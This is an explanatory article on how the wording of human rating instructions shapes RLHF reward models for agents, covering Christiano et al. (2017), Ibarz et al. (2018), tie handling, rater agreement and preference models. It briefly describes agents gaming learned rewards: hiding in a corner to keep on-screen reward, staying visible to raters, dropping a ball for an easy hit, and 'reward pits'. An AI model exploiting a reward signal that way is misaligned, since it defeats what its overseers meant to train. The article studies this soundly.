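# How the Wording of Rating Instructions Shapes Human Feedback on AI Agents

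## How human ratings train and test an agent

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions step by step, in a game, a simulation, a robot or a computer. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. In an arcade game, the score can serve as the reward. For a robot that tidies a kitchen, nobody has a formula for "tidy", and a crude substitute, such as counting the objects on the floor, rewards a robot that sweeps everything under the sofa.

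Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent using people's judgements instead of a scoring formula. Raters watch short clips of the agent and say which behaviour is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and then scores the agent's behaviour far more often than people could.

Raters follow written instructions, which settle questions that sensible people could answer differently. Suppose a clip shows an agent losing a game from an already hopeless position. One rater might mark it down for the loss, while another might give it credit for sound moves. Whoever writes the instructions has to decide whether raters should judge only what they see happen, or also the quality of the agent's decisions, the situation it started from and what happened out of view. That decision changes the ratings, and through them what the agent learns.

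### One label's path through training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used simulated robots and Atari games to test a procedure that a lot of later work follows. Suppose the procedure is used to train a simulated robot to put a cup on a table. At first the robot moves more or less at random while software records it. The software then shows a rater two clips from the recording, each a second or two long. In clip A the gripper closes on the cup, and in clip B the arm swings past it. The rater picks A, and the software adds both clips to a database with a label, μ, that puts all its weight on A.

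Raters' time is limited, so it matters which pairs they are shown. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

The reward model is a neural network that takes in what the agent observed and did at one moment and returns a number, the predicted reward. Adding up these numbers over clip A gives a total, R(A), and the same sum over clip B gives R(B). The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two totals into a chance that the rater prefers A:

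$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The predicted chance of A is the logistic function of the difference between R(A) and R(B). If the two totals are equal, the chance is 50%. If R(A) is 3 and R(B) is 2, it is about 73%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' points to predict who wins.

Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as likely as possible, by lowering the cross-entropy loss:

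$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu(A) \log P(A \succ B) + \mu(B) \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

The loss is a sum over all pairs in the database. If the model predicts a 73% chance that the rater picks A, picking A adds 0.31 to the loss and picking B adds 1.31. Each label pushes the difference between the totals by the gap between the label and the prediction, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 in the opposite direction for B. A label therefore has the most effect when it contradicts the model's current prediction.

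These formulas rest on two assumptions. The first is that raters judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) calls this sum the partial return and compares it with alternatives such as regret, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones. The second, in the plain formula, is that raters almost never make mistakes on obvious pairs, but people misclick and lose concentration. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95% and keeps one slip on an easy pair from distorting the fit very much.

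Once the reward model has its first labels, the agent trains on the model's scores as if they came from the environment. It begins to do things the early clips never showed, such as reaching the cup regularly and perhaps knocking it over. So the software draws new clips, raters compare them, and the cycle repeats. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning instead, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

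### Ties and "can't tell"

Christiano and colleagues let raters answer that two clips were equally good, and recorded μ as one half for each. Training treats this label as evidence that the two behaviours are worth the same, and it pulls the clips' totals together because the loss is lowest when the model predicts 50%. Pairs that a rater could not compare were left out of the database, so a "can't tell" answer had no effect on training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes studies that treat a rater's uncertainty as equal preference, and one that offers no tie option because the researchers considered ties too rare to matter.

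In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) examined how leaving out a tie option distorts the measured difference between two items. They used an extension of Bradley-Terry that adds ties as a third outcome and a parameter θ for how readily people call a tie. If the true difference is 1 and θ is 3, about 48 out of 100 raters would prefer the better item, 11 would prefer the worse one, and the rest would call a tie. If those remaining raters had to choose and did so at random, the better item would end up with about 68 votes. Plain Bradley-Terry would then estimate the difference as 0.77, which keeps the items in the right order but understates the gap between them.

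Recording ties as half and half does not fix the problem because, by the same algebra, a half-and-half label has the same average effect on the fit as a coin toss. The fix is a model that reserves some probability for ties, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) sets out two such models from the statistics of the 1960s and 1970s. It is uncertain how much this matters for agents, because Liu and colleagues tested their method on language-model answers, with other language models supplying the ties. Still, θ depends on how alike two clips must look, under the rating instructions, before the rater may call them equal.

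### Comparisons, scores and marks in time

In a comparison, the rater judges each clip against the other instead of against a separate scale. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In their robot tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from numerical totals, though in the Atari games neither method was consistently better. However, each comparison carries little information. It records which clip the rater preferred but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward the wrong feature. The clips also have to be comparable. If the cup is already in the gripper when clip A begins but across the room when clip B begins, either the instructions must specify whether that head start counts or the rater must decide.

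A score rates a single clip, either with a number from one to five or just as "good" or "bad". Scoring doesn't require a matching clip, but raters have to keep the standard in their heads, where it drifts. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that developers of language models train almost entirely on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary data. He also describes graded comparisons, which record how much better one item is than the other. A five-point scale lets the rater choose a tie, but an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one item.

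Raters can also mark moments within a single recording. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) used this format because its agents took part in open-ended five-minute sessions with people in a simulated house, and no two sessions were alike enough to compare. Raters clicked wherever the agent moved towards or away from its instructed goal, about 14 times per session. The team treated each positive mark as a preference for the later moment over the earlier one, and each negative mark as the reverse. This let them apply the Bradley-Terry formula again, to two moments in one recording. The fitted model assigns every moment a value, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in that value.

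Marking moments within a session avoids the problem of unequal starts, since each session is its own baseline. But the Interactive Agents Team warned that raters tend to mark what they can easily judge immediately. An agent trained on such marks may avoid a step that looks like a setback even when the goal requires it.

No feedback format is best in every respect. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, list seven qualities of feedback, including ease for the rater, precision and independence from context. Choosing a format usually means giving up some of these qualities to gain others.

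### Ratings that train and ratings that test

The same kind of human judgment is used to train an agent, through a reward model, and to evaluate the finished agent. Ratings collected for evaluation should not change the agent.

The Interactive Agents Team used different human judgments for training and testing. It trained the reward model on marks that people placed at particular moments in an interaction. To test the agent, people gave it live instructions and reported whether each interaction had succeeded, and 89% did. The team also ran scripted tests, in which a program checked whether the agent had completed a task. Agents trained directly on the scripted rewards did well on those tests but poorly when people judged them, so the choice of test could have reversed which agent was judged better.

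Training and testing also require different things from raters. Random errors in training labels partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but an evaluation usually relies on fewer judgements. It also has to establish whether the behaviour is good enough, which comparing two poor clips cannot do. Using the same instructions for both creates another risk. If the instructions teach raters to overlook spilled water, the reward model will not penalise spills, and raters in the final test will pass a robot that spills.

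During development, many researchers replace human raters with a synthetic rater, a program that labels clips using the task's true reward. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, accept this as a cheap and fair way to compare algorithms, but object that a synthetic rater never tires or misunderstands the task. It also does not use written instructions, so these experiments cannot show how a change in wording would affect human ratings.

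### What raters are told

Rating instructions are everything raters learn about the task before and during the work. An invented set for the cup robot might run:

*Which clip shows more progress towards getting the cup onto the table? Progress means reaching for the cup, gripping it, carrying it and setting it down. Avoiding spills matters more than progress. Judge only what the clip shows. If the clips look equally good, answer "tie". If you cannot see the cup, answer "can't tell".*

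The opening sentence is the question. The list from reaching to setting down gives the criteria. Longer instructions may expand these criteria into a rubric, a written list that describes what earns each score. The sentence about spills sets the order of priority, and "Judge only what the clip shows" defines which evidence counts. The last two sentences are rules for doubtful cases.

Each part of the instructions can change a label even when the clips stay the same. Suppose clip A shows a fast delivery with a spill and clip B shows a slow one without. Under the instructions above, raters should prefer B. If the priority were reversed, they should prefer A, so μ would shift from B to A and training would push the reward model the opposite way. The rule about evidence matters when a clip opens with the robot standing beside a puddle. A rater who may draw inferences about earlier events will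 blame the robot for the puddle, while one who judges only what the clip shows will not.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that guidelines and worked examples generally improve the data, but can also anchor raters, biasing their later answers towards what they saw in the introduction. Outsiders can seldom check for this. Lambert writes that developers and the firms supplying raters agree on detailed instructions for every task, and that these are normally not shared outside the laboratory.

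### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

Reliability is how consistently the same rater gives the same answer over time and how closely different raters agree. Validity is how well ratings measure what the designer wanted measured. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, because raters who share a camera angle can all make the same mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters could not judge depth from flat video, so the learned reward function missed the intended behaviour.

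Percentage agreement, the simplest measure of reliability, ignores luck. Two people who answer "left" or "right" by tossing coins will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

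If two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each picks "left" 50 times, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If they still agree on 80 pairs but each picks "left" 90 times, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.02 / 0.18, or about −0.11. In the second case, all 80 agreements are on "left", and whenever one rater picks "right", the other picks "left".

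The correction for chance agreement also lowers published figures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a 2020 language-model study by Ziegler and colleagues in which researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with their paid raters 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. The raters had four options, so random answers would match 25% of the time. If all four options were equally popular, the corrected values are roughly 0.47 among researchers and 0.17 or 0.28 between researchers and raters. Agreement between researchers and raters is also relevant to validity, because the researchers knew what they wanted to measure. In a later summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues reached 77% agreement between researchers and raters, or about 0.54 after the same correction for two options. They gave raters detailed instructions, feedback on their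 work and a way to ask questions, so the wording alone cannot explain the result.

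## The instructions given to raters of Atari games and simulated robots

Unlike most developers, Christiano and colleagues published their full instructions to raters. An appendix to their 2017 paper contains one sheet for simulated robots and one for Atari games. Most of the raters were contractors who didn't know the tasks or the algorithm. They compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task and spent three to five seconds on a typical pair, so they needed instructions that settled most doubts in advance.

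*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) followed up the Atari half of the work. Both studies are now dated, with small networks that learned one game or one robot at a time, but other researchers were still reusing clauses from the robot instruction sheet in 2024. Both sheets are clear about whether raters should consider anything beyond the clip.

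### The question and the rule about evidence

On both sheets the rater has to select the clip "in which better things happen". A rater who follows that wording looks for good and bad events, and need not decide which agent is more skilful or more likely to win. The next sentence on each sheet limits the evidence to "events you actually witness in the clip" for robot raters, and to "actions" for Atari raters.

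Taken literally, "event" and "action" can lead to different labels. Suppose that in Pong the opponent misses an easy ball while the agent stands still. The point is an event, but the agent did nothing to earn it. Christiano and colleagues probably intended no difference, because in their own example of a bad Atari clip, an enemy ship shoots the agent, which isn't an action by the agent either.

Researchers who described or rebuilt the procedure worded the question differently. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) announced the results to the public, so their phrasing is not evidence of what contractors read. *rl-teacher* is an open-source version of the system, and *Preference Transformer* (2023) is a later study that used human comparisons of some of the same robots.

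| Where the wording appears | What the rater has to pick |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | the clip "in which better things happen" |
| Leike and colleagues | the clip that "best shows steps towards fulfilling the desired goal" |
| OpenAI | the clip "closest to fulfilling its goal" |
| *rl-teacher* | the clip that "shows better behavior" |
| *Preference Transformer* | the clip "more helpful in achieving the objective of the agent" |

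These questions can have different answers in Reacher, where a simulated arm has to bring a green dot on the arm to a red dot. Suppose the green dot starts far away in clip A and covers half the distance. In clip B it starts close to the target and drifts off slightly, but stays nearer than in A throughout. A rater looking for progress towards the goal picks A, while one looking for the clip closest to the goal picks B. "Better things happen" could support either choice, so Christiano and colleagues added a rule for this one task that the green dot should be as close as possible to the red one, which favours B.

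### Ranked criteria for the robots

Hopper is a one-legged robot and Walker has two legs. For each robot, Christiano and colleagues defined a "center", the point on the body that raters should watch. Hopper's is the joint nearest its pointy end, and Walker's is the joint where the three limbs meet. Without that definition, one rater might follow a leaning robot's foot and another its top, and they would disagree about how far it had moved. The first priority is for the center to move to the right, and for Hopper, moving left is worse than not moving at all. If two clips are roughly tied on rightward movement, the one with the higher center wins.

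These rules can give odd results. Suppose Hopper falls forward in clip A, which moves its center to the right, and hops in place in clip B. Height counts only when the clips tie on rightward movement, so A wins. For *Preference Transformer*, the researchers rated the clips themselves and used a different rule for the same robot. They marked a clip down if the robot landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further, and that rule favors B.

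*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reused the labels collected under the 2023 rule to train agents and compared the results with those from synthetic labels, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. On one Walker dataset, agents scored 90.8 with the human labels and 108.1 with the synthetic ones. On a Hopper dataset, the human labels did slightly better, with 109.3 against 105.7. Raters who mark down an odd gait will sometimes reject the behavior that earns more reward, because the reward is based mainly on speed. This could explain the Walker result, but so could ordinary mistakes by raters.

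Raters are to judge Ant, a four-legged robot, first on whether it stands upright and then on its speed to the right. An upright Ant that stands still beats one that slides quickly to the right on its back. The instructions are ambiguous when both robots have fallen, because the robot with the higher center wins under one clause and the faster one wins under the next. A reward model that adds up scores moment by moment can reproduce this ranking only by giving posture so much weight that no difference in speed can outweigh it.

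*S-EPOA* (2024) used almost the same words for its four-legged robot but removed the ambiguity by placing height last, after posture and speed. For a walking robot, it also put posture first, whereas Christiano and colleagues had put movement first. Either order may be reasonable, but careful raters following the two sheets would give opposite labels when comparing a fast stumble with a slow, upright walk.

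Under the Reacher rule, raters should also prefer an arm that stays at an intermediate distance from the target throughout a clip to one that is near for part of it and far away for the rest. If one arm spends half the clip at 2 centimetres and half at 10, and another spends all of it at 6, their average distance is the same, so a reward equal to minus the distance would score them equally. To agree with the instructions, the reward has to fall faster as the distance grows. With minus the square of the distance, for example, the first arm averages −52 and the steady arm −36. Raters who favour the steady arm therefore teach the reward model to penalise large misses disproportionately. The instructions for the double pendulum, two linked rods balanced on a cart, include a similar rule about height.

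In the Pendulum task, a single rod should point roughly upwards, and it sometimes leaves the screen. Christiano and colleagues warned raters to expect many ties between fallen pendulums and many "can't tell" answers for pendulums out of view. But they told raters to prefer a visible pendulum that has not fallen over one they cannot see. This exception gives a full label to a pair that would otherwise be left out of the database. It also departs from the rule about witnessed events, because the hidden pendulum might be perfectly upright. The exception gives the agent an incentive to stay where raters can see it.

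### What the designers took out of the tasks

The standard versions of these robot tasks subtract reward for large torques (the turning forces at the joints), which a person watching a video cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty, reasoning that a reward function containing it would represent people's preferences badly. Removing it also made the comparison with synthetic raters fairer, since a program that reads the reward directly would have counted torques that people couldn't judge. *Preference Transformer* instead asked raters to favour movement "while minimizing energy costs". Raters can guess at energy use from jerky or wasteful movement, but their guesses may well differ.

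Christiano and colleagues also changed how episodes ended. A robot simulation usually stops when the robot falls over, and an Atari episode stops when the agent runs out of lives. They found that these endings reveal information about the task even to an agent that never sees the reward. They therefore replaced the robots' endings with a penalty in the reward function, and they sent the Atari agents no signal when a life or a game was lost. The agents could then learn what they ought to do, including whether dying was bad, only from the labels.

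Atari games show the score on screen, so a reward model could learn to read it instead of learning what good play looks like. Christiano and colleagues therefore covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also covered the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider, a shooting game, and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

People who are shown a score do not necessarily follow it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's total reward printed above it, as a tiebreaker for unclear pairs. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The volunteers had a description of the task and the total was a reference, so they might have chosen differently if the researchers had told them to maximise it.

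### The Atari sheet

Contractors had to play the game for five minutes before they rated anything. Christiano and colleagues explained that short clips often don't reveal what a game is about, especially to someone who has never played it. OpenAI also noted in its announcement that the method works only as well as the rater's sense of what looks right. Someone who has played BeamRider can tell an enemy ship from a shot and knows when the agent has lost a life. But playing also teaches people what usually follows from a given position, so they may judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next instead of only by what it shows.

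For each game, the sheet has a short list of good and bad events. In BeamRider and Space Invaders, shooting an enemy ship is "good" and getting shot is "very bad". In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle is good, and letting it past one's own is only "bad". In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, changing more blocks is good, while jumping off the side or running into an enemy is very bad. Because "very bad" outweighs "good", raters should prefer a clip in which nothing happens to one in which the agent shoots one ship and then gets shot.

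However, a comparison cannot record how bad "very bad" is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the size of the gap only if its training data happens to include pairs that link the two through intermediate examples.

Christiano and colleagues next tell Atari raters to disregard what happened before the clip began and not to "worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". For example, raters should ignore that an agent has more lives or is on a more advanced level. The robot sheet has no such sentence, perhaps because a robot shows fewer visible signs of its past.

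A short list of questions and answers covers agents that are already dead when the clip starts. If the death itself is not visible, the rater should treat the clip as average play. It therefore rates above a clip in which the agent dies, below one in which the agent shoots a ship, and equal to one in which nothing happens. If the rater sees the death, or thinks a single frame of it might be in the clip, the clip is "definitely bad". These rules penalize the agent for the moment it dies and not for the seconds afterwards, when it can do nothing about it. Raters judge only what they see, with the small exception that they must treat a suspected death as certain.

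Unlike robot raters, Atari raters were also told to choose "can't tell" only when they were really confused. Training drops pairs marked "can't tell" but keeps ties, so a doubtful Atari pair was more likely than a doubtful robot pair to end up in the database, either as a tie or as a guessed preference.

### One pair under two questions

A rater might compare two clips of BeamRider. In clip A, an agent with one life left shoots two enemy ships on the first level. In clip B, an agent with three lives is on a later level, where it fires several times, hits nothing and avoids being shot.

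Under the 2017 instructions, A is clearly better, because it contains two good events and B contains none, and the rater must ignore lives and levels. If the question were "which game is going better?", most raters would pick B, because that agent has got further and can make more mistakes before the game ends. A careful rater could give either answer, depending on the question, since lives and levels do help predict the final scores.

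The two questions push the reward model in opposite directions. As with the cup robot's clips, the pushes from a label for A and a label for B always differ by one full unit, whatever the model predicts beforehand. A change of question that reverses a label therefore has as large an effect as any single answer can have.

The two questions also lead the reward model to reward different things on the screen. After many pairs like this one, a model trained on answers to the first question learns to give high reward when a ship explodes. With the second question, it learns to give high reward for three life symbols and the scenery of a later level, which stay on the screen whether or not the agent does anything useful. An agent could keep collecting that reward by hiding in a corner without losing lives.

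Christiano and colleagues had a practical reason to rule out the second question. They could not restart a game from a chosen position, so the two clips in a pair generally began in different situations, which they acknowledged makes comparisons harder to interpret. Their rule also fits the training formula, in which a clip's appeal is its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. People do not naturally judge this way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that their choices also depend on where a clip starts and ends.

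The instructions also leave out the quality of the agent's decisions. Suppose that in clip A the agent steers into the path of a shot while hitting its second ship, and the clip ends just before the shot lands. No bad event has occurred, so raters following the instructions still prefer A. The reward model can learn that the position is dangerous only if other clips happen to show the shot landing.

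### What the agents learned in 2017

Neither study gave two groups of raters different wordings for the same task. Any evidence that a clause affected training therefore has to come from comparing human labels with synthetic ones, and people differ from a program in many ways besides their instructions. Later work, such as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested the effect of changing the question. There are also few human results. For each task, Christiano and colleagues plotted a single training run with human labels against an average of runs with synthetic labels, five for the robots and three for Atari. One of the authors labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. They did not report how often raters agreed, though they suspected that contractors who shared a run had sometimes judged differently.

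For each robot task, people gave 700 labels. These were usually slightly less useful than synthetic labels, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient. The exception was Ant, where the agent trained on human labels clearly did better. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the instruction to prefer an upright robot. The true reward, which the synthetic labels reflected, already included a bonus for staying upright, but this bonus was less helpful. One plausible reason is that the instruction put posture ahead of everything else, while speed can outweigh a bonus. An agent that learns to stand first then learns to run much more easily. The study did not include a second group of Ant raters without this instruction, which would have tested the explanation.

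In Atari, 5,500 human labels generally worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Human labels did better in Enduro. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it could learn little from the game's own reward or the synthetic labels. The human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which helped the agent so much that it outperformed one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's own reward.

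The Enduro raters' instructions were to favour passing cars and not getting passed. Raters could reasonably have called two clips a tie if no car passed another in either. They preferred the clip in which the agent closed a gap, although the benefit would come only after the clip ended, so they were judging where the visible events were leading as well as counting them. It's hard to say whether they broke the rule about evidence, because the closing gap is visible and "better things happen" is loose enough to include it.

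The Atari sheet also has a second objective for Enduro, "even mode", in which the agent should neither pass other cars nor let them pass. A clip in which it overtakes three cars is excellent under the normal objective but bad under this one. An empty road is also acceptable, so an agent could in principle satisfy the instructions by finding a stretch without traffic. After the researchers provided about 1,300 labels, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of each episode, though changes in the background confused it. An independent reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, got a similar result starting from 500 human comparisons, after its programmer shortened the game so that the weather would not change.

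*LEMUR* (2026) reports a similar, more recent contrast with Cheetah, a simulated running robot. One rater had a short written instruction to prefer fast forward movement, and another had one to prefer calm, low-effort movement. After 200 comparisons each, the first rater's agent took long, bounding strides, and the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. The raters were again the authors, who knew what they were trying to show. Both the Enduro and the Cheetah results also come from changing the goal, so they are weak evidence of how two wordings of the same goal would affect feedback.

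### Qbert and the length of clips

With human labels, the 2017 agent never got past the first level of Qbert. Leike and colleagues listed Qbert and Breakout as games in which the system "failed to work at all". Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. Their Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, in which a character may hop once or twice, and a rater who must ignore everything outside the clip has little to judge by.

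For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used synthetic labels to compare training on clips of about 1.5 seconds with training on single frames. Single frames worked much worse for the same number of labels. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond a certain length, their rating time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip at which this proportional growth held. This is a sensible way to save raters' time, but clips of that length may still be too short for people to rate well.

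*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had participants rate clips of Hopper, a simulated robot. They read instructions, practised on a range of behaviours and then scored clips one at a time. The researchers judged that 50 simulation steps were too few to assess the robot and allowed up to 200, although much longer clips make it harder for the reward model to learn which moments earned the score. Clip length therefore affects how raters apply an instruction such as "Judge only what you see", since a longer clip can show them up to four times as much.

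Qbert's failure cannot have been due to the instructions or the clip length alone. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues again used 1.7-second clips and raters who judged only visible outcomes, yet in Qbert human labels did about as well as synthetic ones. The human labels missed small differences, such as whether the character had covered one block or two, but the learned reward still followed the score over longer stretches of play. The main differences from 2017 were that the agent started by imitating recordings of an expert player and used a different learning algorithm.

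### Deaths, missed balls and mislabelling in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 labels per game, or about nine hours of work at their raters' pace of 750 labels an hour. The raters were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Ibarz and colleagues write only that raters were "instructed as in Christiano et al. (2017) to only judge the outcome visible". The 2017 instruction sheet covers six of the nine games but not Hero, Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, so readers can't tell from either paper what counted as good or bad in those three.

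Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider. The two did similarly in most games, and human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. As in 2017, each of these results comes from a single run with human labels. Ibarz and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to raters trying to shape the agent's behaviour by rewarding what they thought would help it instead of what scores points in the game.

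In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a dangerous temple, the rater punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. As a result, the agent was sometimes rewarded for dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

Ibarz and colleagues treat these choices as the rater's own, but some of them match the 2017 instruction sheet. A rater who followed its advice on dead agents would call any clip with a visible death "definitely bad", whatever the game. For Breakout, the sheet lists hitting the ball with the paddle first, ahead of breaking blocks. If the 2018 raters had the same sheet, they may have been following it, in which case the mismatch was between the sheet and the game's score. The Pong entry, however, mentions only getting the ball past a paddle.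 Even in Pong, raters may not be the whole explanation, because the programmer of the independent reproduction noticed that a reward model trained on synthetic labels also seemed to give a little reward for each hit, perhaps because hits tend to come before points.

In the games that need a lot of exploration, the rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere in particular. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", places where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour because the reward model kept rewarding it, though they had expected the preference to help. The Enduro raters of 2017 had also rewarded progress, with good results. The results probably differed because closing the gap to another car soon leads to passing it, while an agent in a maze can set off in a promising direction again and again without arriving.

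Ibarz and colleagues also estimated that raters mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, or roughly 340 to 680 in a full set, but did not explain how they distinguished mistakes from differences of opinion. Their reward model, like the one from 2017, allowed for about 5% wrong labels on obvious pairs, the lower end of what they observed. When they added errors at similar rates to synthetic labels, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in that game are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, so a few wrong labels can outweigh the few informative ones. The human run in that game therefore had at least two problems, mislabelled pairs and a penalty for dying, and their effects cannot be separated with only one run.

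## Theory: judging what happened or judging the decision

The 2017 Enduro raters gave credit for closing in on another car, although their instructions limited them to what they saw happen. Whether this was a mistake depends on what their choices were supposed to measure. Researchers express this as a preference model, an assumption about how a person's goals lead them to choose between two clips. The usual model adds up the reward within each clip. The main alternatives also account for how good the agent's position was at the start and end, or how good its decisions were.

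### The value of a position

The state value, V(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from state s onward if it always makes the best choice. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. Q equals V for the best action and is lower for any other, with the difference being the expected reward the agent loses by choosing that action.

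Suppose a delivery van drives around a grid. It loses 1 point for each move, earns 1 for collecting a coin, which then disappears, and earns 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. If the van is five moves from the goal, the state value is 50 − 5 = 45. If it steps away from the goal, it loses 1 point and is then six moves away, where the state value is 44, so the action value of that step is 43. The step loses 2 points overall, one for the wasted move and one for the move needed to undo it.

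### Three measures of a clip

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* defines three measures. For a clip that starts in position s₀, ends in position sₙ and brings reward r at each step, they are:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n) - V(s_0)$$

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[\, V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t) \,\right]$$

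Partial return is the total reward collected during a clip. Change in expected return is partial return plus the value of the state where the clip ends, minus the value of the state where it begins, so a clip gets no credit for starting in a good position. Regret is the total of how much worse each action was than the best one available. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two clips on any of these measures to predict which one a person will choose, with the sign reversed for regret because less of it is better.

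For example, two clips both begin five moves from the goal, where the state value is 45. In clip A, the van makes three moves straight towards the goal and ends two moves away, where the state value is 48. The clip's partial return is −3, its change in expected return is −3 + 48 − 45 = 0, and its regret is 0. In clip B, the van steps away from the goal onto a coin, steps away again and then comes back one square. It ends six moves from the goal, where the state value is 44. The clip's partial return is −2, its change in expected return is −2 + 44 − 45 = −3, and its regret is 3.

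Under partial return, a rater who reads the clips correctly picks B with probability 0.73, because B collected one more point. Under regret, a rater who reads them correctly picks A with probability 0.95.

In this game, regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. Every action has one fixed result, so its action value equals its reward plus the value of the next position. Adding the regrets of successive steps cancels the value of each position in the middle of the clip, because that value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

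*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compares two driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the impact. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return ranks the car about to hit the wall higher, because only the scrape lowers the reward within the clip. It favors the BeamRider agent that steers into a shot just before its clip ends for the same reason. In chess or football, where the reward comes at the end, partial return scores almost any two mid-game clips equally.

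The measures agree if both clips start in the same position, run to the end of the game and involve no luck. The final position then has no further value, and the shared starting value cancels out when the clips are compared. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from cutting recordings into short clips.

### When luck decides the outcome

Where chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly, and regret no longer matches change in expected return. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in 10,000 chance of winning 1,000. The average winnings are 0.10, so buying a ticket loses 0.90 on average and the best choice is to walk past. If nothing else is at stake, the measures come out as follows:

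| What the clip shows | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | 999 | 999 | 0.90 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −1 | −1 | 0.90 |
| Walks past | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rater who judges by either of the first two measures will almost certainly pick the winning ticket. Judging by regret makes both purchases equal mistakes, and the rater then has a 0.71 probability of preferring walking past to buying the winning ticket. Change in expected return equals luck minus regret, where luck is how much the results exceed the average for the actions taken. For the winning ticket, luck is 999.9 and regret is 0.9.

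An agent needs to learn which gambles are worth taking, and rankings of outcomes may not contain that information. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves this with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. Raters who always pick the higher partial return rank a win first, the safe option second and a loss last, whether the prize is 9, which makes the gamble a bad one, or 11, which makes it a good one. Raters who judge by regret would rank both the win and the loss above the safe option if the prize were 11, and below it if the prize were 9.

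In principle, raters' errors could provide the missing information, because people make fewer errors when the difference between options is large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose wrongly in about one in 8,100 comparisons between the safe option and a win of 9, and in about one in 59,900 for a win of 11. A few thousand labels could not reveal that difference in error rates.

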